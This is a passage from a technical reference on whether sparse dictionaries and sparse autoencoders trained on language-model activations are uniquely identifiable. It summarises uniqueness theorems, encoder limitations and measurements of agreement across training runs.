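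For larger k, a sample lies in the subspace spanned by its k atoms rather than along a single atom. The proof recovers these subspaces and then uses them to recover the atoms.

The rival has only T possible supports for the kT samples with support S, so by the pigeonhole principle at least k of these samples share a rival support S′. Hillar and Sommer choose the codes so that any k samples with the same support are linearly independent. (The k strengths in a sample can be the powers α, α², …, αᵏ, with a different non-zero α for each sample.) The k samples therefore span the subspace of the atoms in S. They also lie in the span of the rival atoms in S′, which has at most k dimensions, so the two spans are equal.

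The last step of the proof is a combinatorial lemma that if every span of k atoms of D is also a span of k atoms of D′, then the atoms themselves match. For example, when k = 2, the spans are planes. Different pairs of atoms in D span different planes, so the T planes of D match the T planes of D′ one to one.

A rival atom d′₁ spans one plane with d′₂ and another with d′₃. Each plane is also the span of two atoms in D. By the spark condition, two different planes of this kind meet along an atom of D if their pairs share that atom, and only at zero otherwise. Both planes here contain d′₁, so they meet along an atom of D, and d′₁ is a multiple of that atom. For larger k, intersecting spans in this way reduces k to k − 1, and repeating the step leads to single atoms.

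In the example where d₁ and d₂ always occur together, the data determine the plane spanned by the pair but provide no second plane through d₁ or d₂ to intersect it.

### Random and specially placed samples

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, had already proved uniqueness from (k + 1)T samples, k + 1 for each support. Their theorem needs fewer samples because it makes stronger assumptions. Any k + 1 samples with the same support must span k dimensions, and any k + 1 samples with differing supports must span k + 1. Hillar and Sommer point out that the theorem also requires the rival dictionary to satisfy the spark condition and the rival codes to meet the same requirements as the true ones.

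In *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, Cohen and Gillis (2018) object that the condition on samples with differing supports, though mild in practice, comes close to assuming uniqueness.

Hillar and Sommer reach the same count of (k + 1)T without restricting the rival, if the strengths are random. With probability one, k + 1 random samples are then linearly dependent only if they all have the same support. A rival support spans at most k dimensions, so any k + 1 samples assigned to it are dependent and must have the same true support. Each true support has only k + 1 samples, so no rival support can have more than that. There are (k + 1)T samples and T rival supports, so each rival support has exactly the k + 1 samples of one true support. The two supports have the same span, and the lemma applies as before.

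Cohen and Gillis show why the samples must be random or more numerous. They construct nine samples in three dimensions from three atoms, with three on each plane spanned by two of the atoms. These samples have exactly two decompositions, even though each support has k + 1 samples. Random samples have such an arrangement with probability zero, and adding one sample to any of the three planes makes the decomposition unique.

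### How many samples the theorems require

With 16 atoms and k = 3, there are 560 supports, so four random samples from each make 2,240 samples. The deterministic version, in which one fixed set of codes works for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition, requires 3 × 560² = 940,800.

The 2,240 samples are enough only if every support gets four. If each sample's support is instead drawn at random, with all 560 equally likely, about 10,000 samples give a 99% chance that every support has at least four. Hillar and Sommer's formula for this case gives 224,000, but they derived it by assuming that every way of dividing the samples among the supports is equally likely, which is not true of independent draws.

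For 16,384 atoms and k = 64, there are about 3.7 × 10¹⁸⁰ possible supports, so the random version requires about 2.4 × 10¹⁸² samples. A training set of 10¹⁰ activations could contain at most 10¹⁰ of these supports.

These counts are sufficient but not necessary, so a dictionary may still be uniquely determined by less data. Hillar and Sommer note that dictionary learning succeeds in experiments with less data than their bounds require.

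Small patches of natural images illustrate the theory. Dictionary learning usually recovers edge-like patterns from such patches, but after random compression to half the number of dimensions, the learned atoms looked like noise. Correlating the codes with the uncompressed patches still recovered the edge-like patterns, so the codes had kept the original structure. A dictionary can therefore look meaningless even when its codes are right.

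### Square dictionaries

Far fewer samples are enough when there are as many atoms as dimensions. In *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) study an invertible dictionary of K atoms and random codes whose entries are independently non-zero with probability θ. They prove that a number of samples proportional to K log K determines the dictionary with high probability if θ is at least 1/K and below a fixed constant. For 16 atoms, K log K is about 44, but the theorem does not give the constant of proportionality.

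Their proof follows each atom across the samples. Let the samples be the columns of a matrix X and their codes the columns of Z, so that X = DZ. Row i of Z lists the activations of atom i. Because D is invertible, the rows of X and the rows of Z have the same linear combinations.

A row of Z has about θp non-zero entries across p samples. A combination of two rows usually has more, because the two atoms are mostly active on different samples. Spielman and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every combination of two or more rows has more than (11/9)θp non-zero entries, while no single row has more than (10/9)θp. The sparsest combinations of the rows of X are therefore the rows of Z, up to scale, and these determine D.

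When each code contains only about one atom, the number of samples cannot be much smaller than K log K, where K is the number of atoms. Every atom must appear at least once, and collecting all K by chance takes about that many draws.

This argument does not apply to overcomplete dictionaries, because X then has fewer rows (N) than Z (K), and in general no combination of X's rows equals a single row of Z.

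Even when the data determine a unique dictionary, it can be hard to find. Spielman and colleagues give an algorithm that searches for the sparse rows by linear programming. They guarantee its success only with about K² log² K samples and at most about √K active atoms per sample. They also prove that algorithms of this kind fail when the number of active atoms per sample reaches the order of √(K log K).

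Cohen and Gillis do not assume random codes. They prove that, for a square dictionary, on the order of K³/(K − k)² samples are enough to determine the dictionary uniquely if the samples are well spread. When a fixed share of each code is zero, this number grows only in proportion to K.

### Fewer supports and noisy data

An overcomplete dictionary can also be unique without data from every support. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) replaces full coverage with the singleton intersection property, which requires that, for each atom, the supports containing it have no other atom in common. This property fails when two atoms always occur together or when a child never occurs without its parent. In both cases the dictionary cannot be unique, because we can replace d₂ with d₂ + cd₁ as above.

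A small number of supports can have the property. For example, if the 16 atoms are arranged in a circle, the 16 sets of three neighbours have it. Atom 3 belongs to {1, 2, 3}, {2, 3, 4} and {3, 4, 5}, which have only atom 3 in common. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem also requires every atom to belong to the same number of supports, as it does here. The theorem then requires (k − 1)T + 1 = 1,121 samples per support, or 17,936 in total, compared with 940,800 samples across 560 supports in Hillar and Sommer's deterministic theorem.

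The number of samples per support remains high because a rival dictionary may still use any of the T supports. For 16,384 atoms and k = 64, a circle of 16,384 supports is enough, but the theorem requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸² samples for each. If k stays fixed, the total grows only polynomially with the number of atoms. In simulations of small cases, Garfinkle and Hillar found that a small fraction of the number that guarantees uniqueness was almost always enough. They describe finding the necessary number as an open problem.

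They also show that the dictionary can be unique when some codes are not. Suppose k = 2 and the dictionary contains the five coordinate directions in five dimensions, d₁ to d₅, and a sixth atom, d₆ = d₁ + d₃ + d₅. The spark condition fails because the vector d₁ + d₃ equals d₆ − d₅ and so has two 2-sparse codes. But if the six atoms are arranged in order around a circle, data with enough samples from each pair of neighbours still determine the dictionary. The ambiguous vector could come only from atoms 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, or from atoms 5 and 6 in one exact proportion.

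With noise, the data can determine the atoms only approximately. Suppose a rival dictionary reconstructs every noise-free vector Dz to within ε. If the noise has length at most η and the rival fits the noisy data to within η, then ε is at most 2η. Garfinkle and Hillar prove that, if ε is small enough, each true atom is within C₁ε of a rescaled rival atom. Halving the noise therefore halves the bound on the error.

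The constant C₁ depends on the dictionary, the supports and the strengths, and in general nobody can compute it efficiently. For k = 1 with one sample per atom, C₁ is 1 divided by the smallest strength. If every atom then occurs with strength 2 and ε is 0.1, the error in each atom is at most 0.05.

The limit on ε is necessary. If the atoms are perpendicular unit vectors and each occurs alone with strength 1, the limit is 0.71. At that error, a rival dictionary can replace two atoms with their average, which is 0.71 away from each, so we can no longer tell from the data that there are two atoms.

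With somewhat more samples, the theorem also covers rival dictionaries that have more atoms than the true one. In the circular arrangement with 16 true atoms, a rival with 17 atoms must contain at least 14 of the true ones, up to noise, and a rival with 18 must contain at least 12. The theorem no longer guarantees that a rival with 24 atoms contains any of them.

Noise also sets a minimum on the amount of data needed. *DB-KSVD* (2025) describes a lower bound by Jung and colleagues for codes with Gaussian strengths and Gaussian noise. The bound is proportional to K², where K is the number of atoms, and inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio.

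These uniqueness theorems hold for sparsity measured by the number of active atoms, and they do not automatically apply to an L1 penalty. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (2019) shows that, for square dictionaries, the true dictionary may not have the lowest L1 penalty even when the data are simple. The same happened earlier with data that filled a square, where atoms along the diagonals had a lower penalty than atoms along the axes. For dictionaries with independent atoms, Hu and Huang have since proved uniqueness under a different criterion, which minimises a volume. *BLISS* (2026) explains that their result depends on geometric conditions on the codes, so it too requires suitable data as well as a suitable dictionary.

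## Uniqueness theorems for sparse autoencoders and their assumptions

The classical theorems allow any method of finding the codes. An SAE has only its one-step encoder, σ(Ex + b). A uniqueness theorem for SAEs therefore has to show that such a simple encoder can produce the required codes, or settle for approximate ones. (The counterexamples, the test of the round-trip property and the numerical estimates below are this reference's own, except where the text names a source.)

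### Tied weights and features that almost never occur together

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies a tied SAE with no biases and no sparsity penalty. The activation is D\*z\*, where the entries of z\* are independent and each is zero with the same probability S. The uniqueness theorem assumes that S approaches 1, so that inputs with two or more active features hardly affect the loss. It also assumes that the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product. The theorem states that D\* is then the only optimal dictionary, up to the order of its atoms.

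D\* is optimal because the code is exact when only one feature is present. If that feature is i, with strength s, the tied encoder gives latent i a pre-activation of s. Every other latent gets s times an inner product that is zero or negative, and ReLU sets any negative value to zero.

When several features are present, the code can be wrong. Cui and colleagues give an example with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. These add up to the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the tied encoder's code is (0.5, 0.2, 0). The code puts the second feature at 0.2 instead of 1.0 and the third at 0 instead of 0.8, so the first latent is the most active even though the second feature is the strongest.

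The reconstruction in this example is exact, but no encoder could have recovered the strengths. The second and third features point in opposite directions, so the activation depends only on the difference between their strengths. Strengths of 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activation.

In their other example, the encoder itself causes part of the problem. Three features point in directions 120 degrees apart, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The three directions add up to zero, so subtracting 0.3 from every strength leaves the activation unchanged, and the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) reconstructs it exactly with two active latents. The tied encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), which gives a squared reconstruction error of 0.03.

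Cui and colleagues also state that the true directions are optimal at any level of sparsity if they form opposite pairs or regular polygons, even when the SAE has spare latents. The second example contradicts this. With a fourth latent, the atoms u, −u, v and −v reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, while the three true directions leave an error. Their proof shows that the residual averages to zero, which does not guarantee that the loss is minimal.

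The uniqueness theorem has a similar gap. If the four features are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the SAE has four latents, every inner product between different features is 0 or −1, so the assumptions hold. But we can still rotate the four atoms together by any angle without losing accuracy. The proof covers the case of two perpendicular features and then extends the conclusion to all dictionaries without further argument.

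Even a repaired theorem would cover few real SAEs, because at most 2N non-zero vectors in N dimensions can have no positive inner products between them. The SAEs that Cui and colleagues trained on the language model Pythia-160M had 32 latents per dimension. Their synthetic test also exceeded this limit, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. In that test, the average number of true features activating each latent still fell as the features became sparser, so the predicted trend held in a case the proof doesn't cover.

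The sparsity assumption is also strong. Suppose there are 16,384 equally common features, and only 1% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. Each feature can then occur in only about one input in 820,000, and 98% of inputs contain no feature. SAEs for language models, however, typically use dozens of latents on every input.

Finally, the theorem does not cover untied weights. Even if two perpendicular features never occur together, the sheared solution from the quadrant example reconstructs them as well as the true atoms do. Tang and colleagues assume similar sparsity but allow untied weights, so they find many solutions.

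### The round-trip argument for TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues argue that training pushes a TopK SAE towards the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem. TopK makes the codes k-sparse, and minimising the error makes the reconstruction accurate. For the spark condition, they rely on what they call the round-trip property: if we decode a code f and encode the result, we get f back,

TopK(EDf + b) = f

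This property implies the spark condition. If two k-sparse codes had the same reconstruction, the encoder would receive the same input for both and could return only one of them.

Their appendix requires the property for every k-sparse f and derives it from zero error on the training data and from reachability, which means that every k-sparse code is the code of some training input. If x has the code f and the error is zero, then x = Df, so encoding Df returns f. Zero error alone would show only that f and the encoder's output have the same reconstruction, and they could still differ unless the spark condition already held.

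However, no one-step encoder can have the round-trip property if k is at least 2 and the dictionary is overcomplete. Consider a code with strength s₁ on latent i and s₂ on latent j. TopK leaves the values it keeps unchanged, so latent i returns the correct strength only if

(eᵢ · dᵢ)s₁ + (eᵢ · dⱼ)s₂ + bᵢ = s₁

This holds for all positive strengths only if eᵢ · dᵢ = 1, eᵢ · dⱼ = 0 and bᵢ = 0. If every pair of latents can be active together, these conditions must hold for all i and j with i ≠ j, so ED must be the K-by-K identity matrix. That is impossible because ED has rank at most N, which is less than K.

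The argument applies to tied and untied weights, and to ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK. The appendix by Song and colleagues uses the decoder's atoms as encoder rows, so the property would require all K atoms to be perpendicular to one another in that case. The obstacle disappears when k = 1, as in the earlier example of slack in the encoder rows.

The argument still fails without reachability. Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires samples from every support. If an SAE reconstructed all of these samples exactly, the theorem would make its codes equal to the true ones up to permutation and scaling, and the equation above would again force ED to be the identity. An overcomplete one-step SAE with k of at least 2 therefore cannot meet all the theorem's premises.

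We can also estimate how far it must miss them. If every alignment score eᵢ · dᵢ is 1, the rank limit implies that the other entries of ED have an average square of at least

(K − N) / (N(K − 1))

Song and colleagues tested their argument on synthetic data with N = 8, K = 16 and k = 3, where this bound is 0.067. The strengths had variance 1 and each active latent received interference from two others, so the typical error in an activation was at least √(2 × 0.067) = 0.37.

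Despite this, their TopK SAE came close to the true dictionary. After matching, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. The 50,000 samples included about 89 for each of the 560 supports, far more than the four that the classical theorem requires when strengths are random, so the data determined the dictionary. This is good evidence for TopK in a small, well-matched problem, but the theorem does not explain why training came so close with an encoder that could not compute the exact codes.

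### The amortisation gap

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) compares an SAE's encoder with an algorithm that searches for the best sparse code separately for each input. The encoder is "amortised" because it learns during training to produce codes in a single step, instead of running a new search for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's codes and the optimal ones.

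The gap is provably nonzero if features outnumber dimensions (K > N), at least two features can be active together, and the true dictionary satisfies a restricted isometry condition. The last assumption ensures that an ideal sparse coder would succeed, so the gap comes from the encoder. The encoder fails because its pre-activations Ex + b can vary in only N dimensions, while the sparse codes are spread over all K.

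An encoder can misidentify the active features even when the dictionary is exactly right. The earlier dictionary of four coordinate directions and d₅ = (½, ½, ½, ½) has spark 5, so with k = 2 every 2-sparse code is unique. The activation (1, 0.8, 0, 0) contains features 1 and 2. A tied encoder computes the pre-activations 1, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0.9, so TopK keeps latents 1 and 5. An analyst would wrongly conclude that feature 5 is present and feature 2 is absent. The squared error is 0.73, while the optimal code has zero error. Different encoder rows could fix the code for this input, but no choice of rows gives exact codes for every pair of features.

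O'Neill and Klindt also measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. When they trained encoders to predict the known codes, encoders with a hidden layer consistently beat the one-step encoder, and wider hidden layers did better.

Nelson and colleagues isolated the encoder's effect in a larger test, with 4,096 features in 768 dimensions. They used SAEs whose TopK step selects by absolute value and allows negative activations. The dictionaries from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.94. The overlap between the two supports (the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either) was only 0.49 when each SAE's own encoder computed the codes, but 0.91 when a greedy sparse coding algorithm computed them from the same dictionaries. Most of the disagreement in codes therefore came from the encoders.

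On activations from Pythia-160M, the result was reversed. The supports overlapped by 0.63 when found with the SAEs' own encoders and by 0.40 when found with the greedy algorithm. A better search for sparse codes does not guarantee more consistent codes when the dictionaries differ or have many nearly equivalent codes.

An encoder may still do well on typical inputs even when exact codes are impossible. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that the number of dimensions needs to grow only in proportion to k log K for a linear readout to work with high probability on a given set of active features. A worst-case guarantee requires quadratic growth.

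### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability for the encoder and decoder together. Train two SAEs on unlimited data from the same distribution, with codes f(x) and f′(x) and dictionaries D and D′. The SAE is nearly identifiable if some reordering Π of the latents, with possible sign changes, gives

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z  and  ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

for almost every input. The definition has content only if the two bounds are small, since any two SAEs with bounded codes satisfy it for large enough ε_z and ε_D.

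The condition on codes is necessary because a perfectly stable dictionary can leave the codes undetermined, as their impossibility theorem shows. The proof constructs such a dictionary with k perpendicular atoms and two more atoms in the plane spanned by two of them. For k = 2, the atoms could be (1, 0) and (0, 1), together with (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) rescaled to length one. The activation (1, 1) then has the code (1, 1) on the first pair and about (0.75, 0.75) on the second. Two encoders can therefore use different pairs and produce the same reconstruction.

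This result concerns a specially built dictionary and does not show that trained SAEs behave this way. All its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so with k = 40 the SAE could reconstruct only 40 of Pythia's 768 dimensions. The alternative encoder can be any continuous function, not necessarily a one-step encoder, and it may use negative activations. The theorem does show, however, that stable atoms do not guarantee stable codes.

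### Near-identifiability from the observed supports

The classical restricted isometry condition is impractical to check because it covers every combination of atoms. Nelson and colleagues replace it with an approximate restricted isometry property (aRIP) that covers only combinations the data produce. For two independent inputs, let S be the set of latents active on either one, and let D_S contain the atoms of those latents. The aRIP holds at level δ if, for almost every such pair of inputs, D_S satisfies the restricted isometry inequality with constant δ for every code on S. If δ is below 1, the atoms in D_S are linearly independent.

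Their main theorem states that two SAEs have nearly the same dictionary and codes if both meet these conditions:

- The aRIP holds with δ below 1.
- For each latent, some two observed supports have only that latent in common. For any two latents, some two observed supports contain one each and do not overlap.
- On each observed support, the codes fill a region with positive k-dimensional volume.
- The activations are bounded, and the reconstruction error never exceeds a limit that depends on k, δ and the variety of the codes.
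- Given its support, each code is the least-squares solution, so no other activations of the same latents would reconstruct the input better.

The proof resembles that of Hillar and Sommer, with small angles in place of exact equalities. It shows that there are k sufficiently different inputs that all have support S in one SAE and support T in the other. If both SAEs reconstruct these inputs well, the subspaces spanned by the atoms in S and in T must nearly coincide. Applying this to two supports that share only latent i then locates that latent's atom.

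Let ε be the largest error and let ζ measure the variety of the k inputs, as the smallest singular value of the matrix of their codes. Each atom lies within

2(1 + 2/α)η,  with η = 2√k ε / (ζ√(1 − δ))

of its counterpart. Here α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²), which falls from 1 to 0 as δ rises from 0 to 1. If everything else stays fixed, the differences between the two dictionaries and between their codes vanish as ε approaches zero.

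The theorem compares SAEs that already reconstruct well and does not show that training will find them. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise treats successful optimisation as a requirement separate from identifiability and enough data.

### How far trained SAEs are from these conditions

The error limit is the hardest condition to meet. It requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2))

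For k = 40, this limit on the error is at most ζ/152, even with perpendicular atoms. Nelson and colleagues scale activations to length one, so ζ can hardly exceed 1 and the error would have to stay below about 0.0066 on every input. Their TopK SAE for Pythia-160M had an average squared error of 0.166, which corresponds to an error of about 0.41, roughly 60 times the largest possible limit.

The value of ζ that the proof guarantees is much smaller. A second SAE with 4,096 latents and k = 40 could assign the inputs from one support to any of about 3 × 10⁹⁶ supports, and the proof must cover all of them. For activations of length one, this makes the guaranteed ζ smaller than 10⁻³⁹⁰⁰. The theorem is therefore useful for understanding the limit of vanishing error, but it gives no usable error bound for a real SAE.

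Meeting the limit is sufficient but not necessary. On synthetic data, SAEs with a multistep encoder agreed almost perfectly at an average squared error of 0.001. This corresponds to an error of about 0.03, which is nearly five times the most generous limit.

The aRIP is easier to measure. If the atoms in S were perpendicular, all the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S would be 1, so Nelson and colleagues compute the average squared deviation from 1. They use the 80 latents with the largest pre-activations on a single input instead of using pairs of inputs. For the TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the average was 0.183, compared with about 0.103 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions. The typical deviation is the square root of 0.183, or about 0.43, and δ must be higher because it depends on the largest deviation.

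A few pairs of nearly parallel or opposite atoms can bring δ close to 1. The condition on supports ensures that any two latents appear together in S for some pair of inputs, so δ is at least the absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms in the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues note that trained SAEs often contain nearly opposite atoms because their activations cannot be negative. Such a pair can spoil the bound even if its two latents never fire on the same input.

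The condition on supports also fails if some latent fires on every input, because any two supports then share that latent and so cannot share only a different one. With feature absorption, the theorem may apply to a wrong dictionary and not to the true one, which is possible because it concerns agreement between runs. Under the true dictionary, the latent for "short" never fires without the one for "starts with S", which breaks the condition. Under the absorbing dictionary, each of these latents can fire without the other, so the condition can hold.

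The condition on the variety of codes replaces an earlier one that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues found the error while formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original version assumed k sufficiently different codes with the same support in the first SAE, but the proof also requires the corresponding inputs to share a support in the second. The new condition fails where an SAE uses k latents to describe data with fewer than k degrees of freedom. They consider this case pathological, but it may be less rare than they suggest, since TopK activates k latents on every input, however few features vary there.

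If the inputs with each support vary in every direction, as they would with a little noise, a one-step encoder satisfies the least-squares condition exactly only if its weights are tied and all atoms that occur together are perpendicular. The condition requires the encoder row of latent i to lie in the span of every support that contains i. Two of these spans share only the line through dᵢ, so the row must equal the atom. The row must also be perpendicular to every atom that is ever active with dᵢ. A more elaborate encoder avoids these restrictions.

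### Theorems about optimal dictionaries without an encoder

Several results from 2026 avoid the encoder problem by studying optimal sparse codes, so they describe what an SAE would learn if its amortisation gap were small.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, extend the classical uniqueness result to rival dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that the activations are exact combinations of at most k out of K atoms, with non-negative strengths, and that no combination of 2k atoms comes close to cancelling out. They also assume richly varied data for every set of k atoms. Under these assumptions, no other exact dictionary whose atoms meet the same non-cancellation condition can use fewer than k active atoms per input. A dictionary with fewer than K atoms must use at least 2k of them on some inputs.

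For example, they imagine someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so the vocabulary would be no smaller and the description would be longer.

Their second theorem covers a dictionary with only m atoms, fewer than the true number, whose loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Such a dictionary approximately recovers every true atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the atoms after the m most common ones. The theorem also requires that, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows like √m. In their simulations, many more atoms were recoverable than the theorem guarantees.

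The theorem guarantees less when a child feature occurs only with its parent because, as in the classical setting, the data do not determine the child's direction. We can subtract any positive multiple of the parent's atom from the child's without changing the reconstruction or which latents fire, since the parent latent's activation can increase to compensate. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary identifies the inputs in which the parent and each child are active, but not the features' exact directions. Their proof covers families with one parent and two children, where exactly one child is active whenever the parent is.

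Full absorption instead adds the parent's atom to the child's, so the parent latent's activation equals the parent's strength minus the child's. Peng and colleagues rule out full absorption by assuming that the child can be stronger than the parent, which would make this activation negative. If the two strengths are always equal, as in the "short" example, absorption remains possible.

An L1 penalty leads to a different conclusion. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that every local optimum must satisfy on a given data set, without assuming anything about how the data arose. One condition relates the cosine similarities between atoms to the codes observed while a given latent is off. If a child latent is always off when its parent is off, this condition can hold only if their atoms point in the same direction. An optimal dictionary with an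 L1 penalty therefore cannot contain both as separate latents. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active atoms, and merging the two latents does not improve that objective when the limit leaves room for both.

All these guarantees depend on whether a real encoder comes close to the optimal codes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, recommends checking recovery guarantees separately for each distribution of features and each method of inferring them.

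The theorems also assume that activations are sparse combinations of fixed directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* that training a classifier can produce such activations. They assume that the labels depend on k-sparse hidden variables through a matrix A\* that satisfies the spark condition, and that the network reaches the lowest possible loss. If the network's representation has enough dimensions, the part that affects the classifier's output is then a linear function of the hidden variables. This function's matrix has the same null space as A\*, so it also satisfies the spark condition. With too few dimensions, the best representation is generally non-linear, and no dictionary of fixed directions describes it exactly.

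Even with enough dimensions, the theorem does not constrain the part of the representation that the classifier ignores. That part can be an arbitrary non-linear function of the hidden variables, and an SAE trained on the whole activation must also reconstruct it.

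## How far independently trained sparse autoencoders agree

The uniqueness theorems require smaller reconstruction errors and more varied data than real SAEs have, so they do not predict how much two training runs will agree. Researchers measure agreement by training several SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds and comparing the dictionaries. Their results range from 30% to 94% of latents in common, partly because they count agreement differently and partly because they train different kinds of SAE.

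### How to compare two dictionaries

Comparing two SAEs begins with pairing their latents. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of latents. EleutherAI, a research group, needed eight hours and more than 300 GB of memory to match two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each. A faster method pairs each latent with its nearest neighbour in the other SAE and allows several latents to share a partner. The choice of method seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and obtained nearly the same set of matched latents, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1.

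Song and colleagues summarise the similarities by averaging the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms, a measure they call the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). Most others count the pairs above a threshold, usually 0.7. The same average can correspond to different counts. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.8, so all of them pass the threshold, or that 80% of pairs match perfectly and the rest not at all, so only 80% pass.

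EleutherAI chose a threshold of 0.7 because it excluded over 99% of the latents whose encoder rows and atoms led to different partners. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found the same threshold for GPT-2 by adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every atom in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the reconstruction error. More similar latents tended to increase it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. But the threshold for Gemma 2 2B was about 0.4, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 may be stricter for some models than for others.

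A similarity of 0.7 is far above chance. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the nearest to a given direction has a similarity of only about 0.14. When Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) randomly rotated one of two trained dictionaries in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, no pair of features between them reached 0.7.

The threshold is also lenient because two latents can pass it and still differ in meaning. If "cat" and "car" are perpendicular, an equal mixture of the two has a similarity of 0.71 with each. The four-atom dictionary in the plane therefore still matches itself after a rotation of 45 degrees, the rotation that changes it most. The absorbing dictionary for "short" also matches the true one, because the atoms c and p + c have a similarity of 0.71, and so do the encoder rows p and p − c.

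Paulo and Belrose use a stricter, two-sided test. They run the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the atoms, and they count a latent as shared only if both runs give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7. This test also counts encoder differences that don't change the codes as disagreement. In the earlier two-atom example with TopK, the encoder rows (1, 0) and (1, −2) give identical codes with identical atoms, but the similarity between the rows is 0.45, so the latent would fail.

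### Shared latents and orphans

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of an MLP sublayer in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. By the two-sided test, they shared 42% of their latents. An earlier post from the researchers' organization, EleutherAI, had reported 53% for the same kind of experiment. The latents fell into two groups, those with close counterparts in the other SAE and "orphans" whose partners were mostly unrelated to them. SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

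They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same independent 42% chance of recurring in each other run, only about 1% would have had no counterpart. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The latents that fired least often mostly had no counterpart, and those that fired most often mostly recurred in every run, but some latents without a counterpart fired more often than some that all nine SAEs shared.

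Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents or the number active per input, and it rose with longer training. They took the rise as evidence that feature absorption was not the main cause of disagreement, since longer training tends to increase absorption.

Many orphans were interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted which texts activated it. Latents that recurred in more runs scored higher on average, but some orphans also scored well. One orphan responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was matched with in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the alignment between the two was only 0.10.

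A convincing description is weak evidence that another run would find the same latent. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with SAEs trained on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Some latents still got high scores for their descriptions, but few recurred across runs.

### Agreement with known features

Synthetic data let researchers compare an SAE with the true dictionary as well as with other runs. In the eight-dimensional test by Song and colleagues, TopK reached a similarity of 0.97 to the true atoms, but the standard SAE (ReLU with an L1 penalty) reached only 0.63. That is close to chance, because 16 random directions would score about 0.6. The features' strengths were Gaussian, so half of them were negative, and a ReLU latent cannot represent negative ones. This may partly explain the standard SAE's low score.

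During training, agreement between runs rose along with similarity to the true dictionary, and the two ended at comparable values. Song and colleagues therefore propose using agreement between runs as a proxy for recovery when the true dictionary is unknown.

The proxy is less accurate when the SAE has spare latents. With 160 latents for 80 features, the similarity to the truth was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues explain that several latents can match one feature about equally well, so each run may select different ones. The scoring also contributes to the gap, because the comparison with the truth uses only the best 80 latents, while the comparison between runs uses all 160. If the best 80 agreed between runs at 0.95, the other 80 would need to average only 0.59 to give 0.77 overall. Two runs could therefore agree on every true feature and differ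 mainly in their spare latents.

Both numbers fell, to 0.75 and 0.60, when the SAEs had too few latents (80 for 800 features). In a version where some groups of features were more common than others, the number of latents per group grew as the group's frequency to the power of 1.4, so a group twice as common as another got about 2.6 times as many latents. A single SAE can therefore have more latents than it needs for common features and too few for rare ones.

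Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on Pythia-160M's residual stream, the running vector that each layer of the model reads and adds to. The average similarity between TopK runs was about 0.80. It was 0.51 for latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, 0.84 for those that fired between 54 and 1,200 times, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. They had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical result.

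They also asked a language model to rate how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average rating was 8.3 for pairs with a similarity above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs.

### Latents that rarely recur

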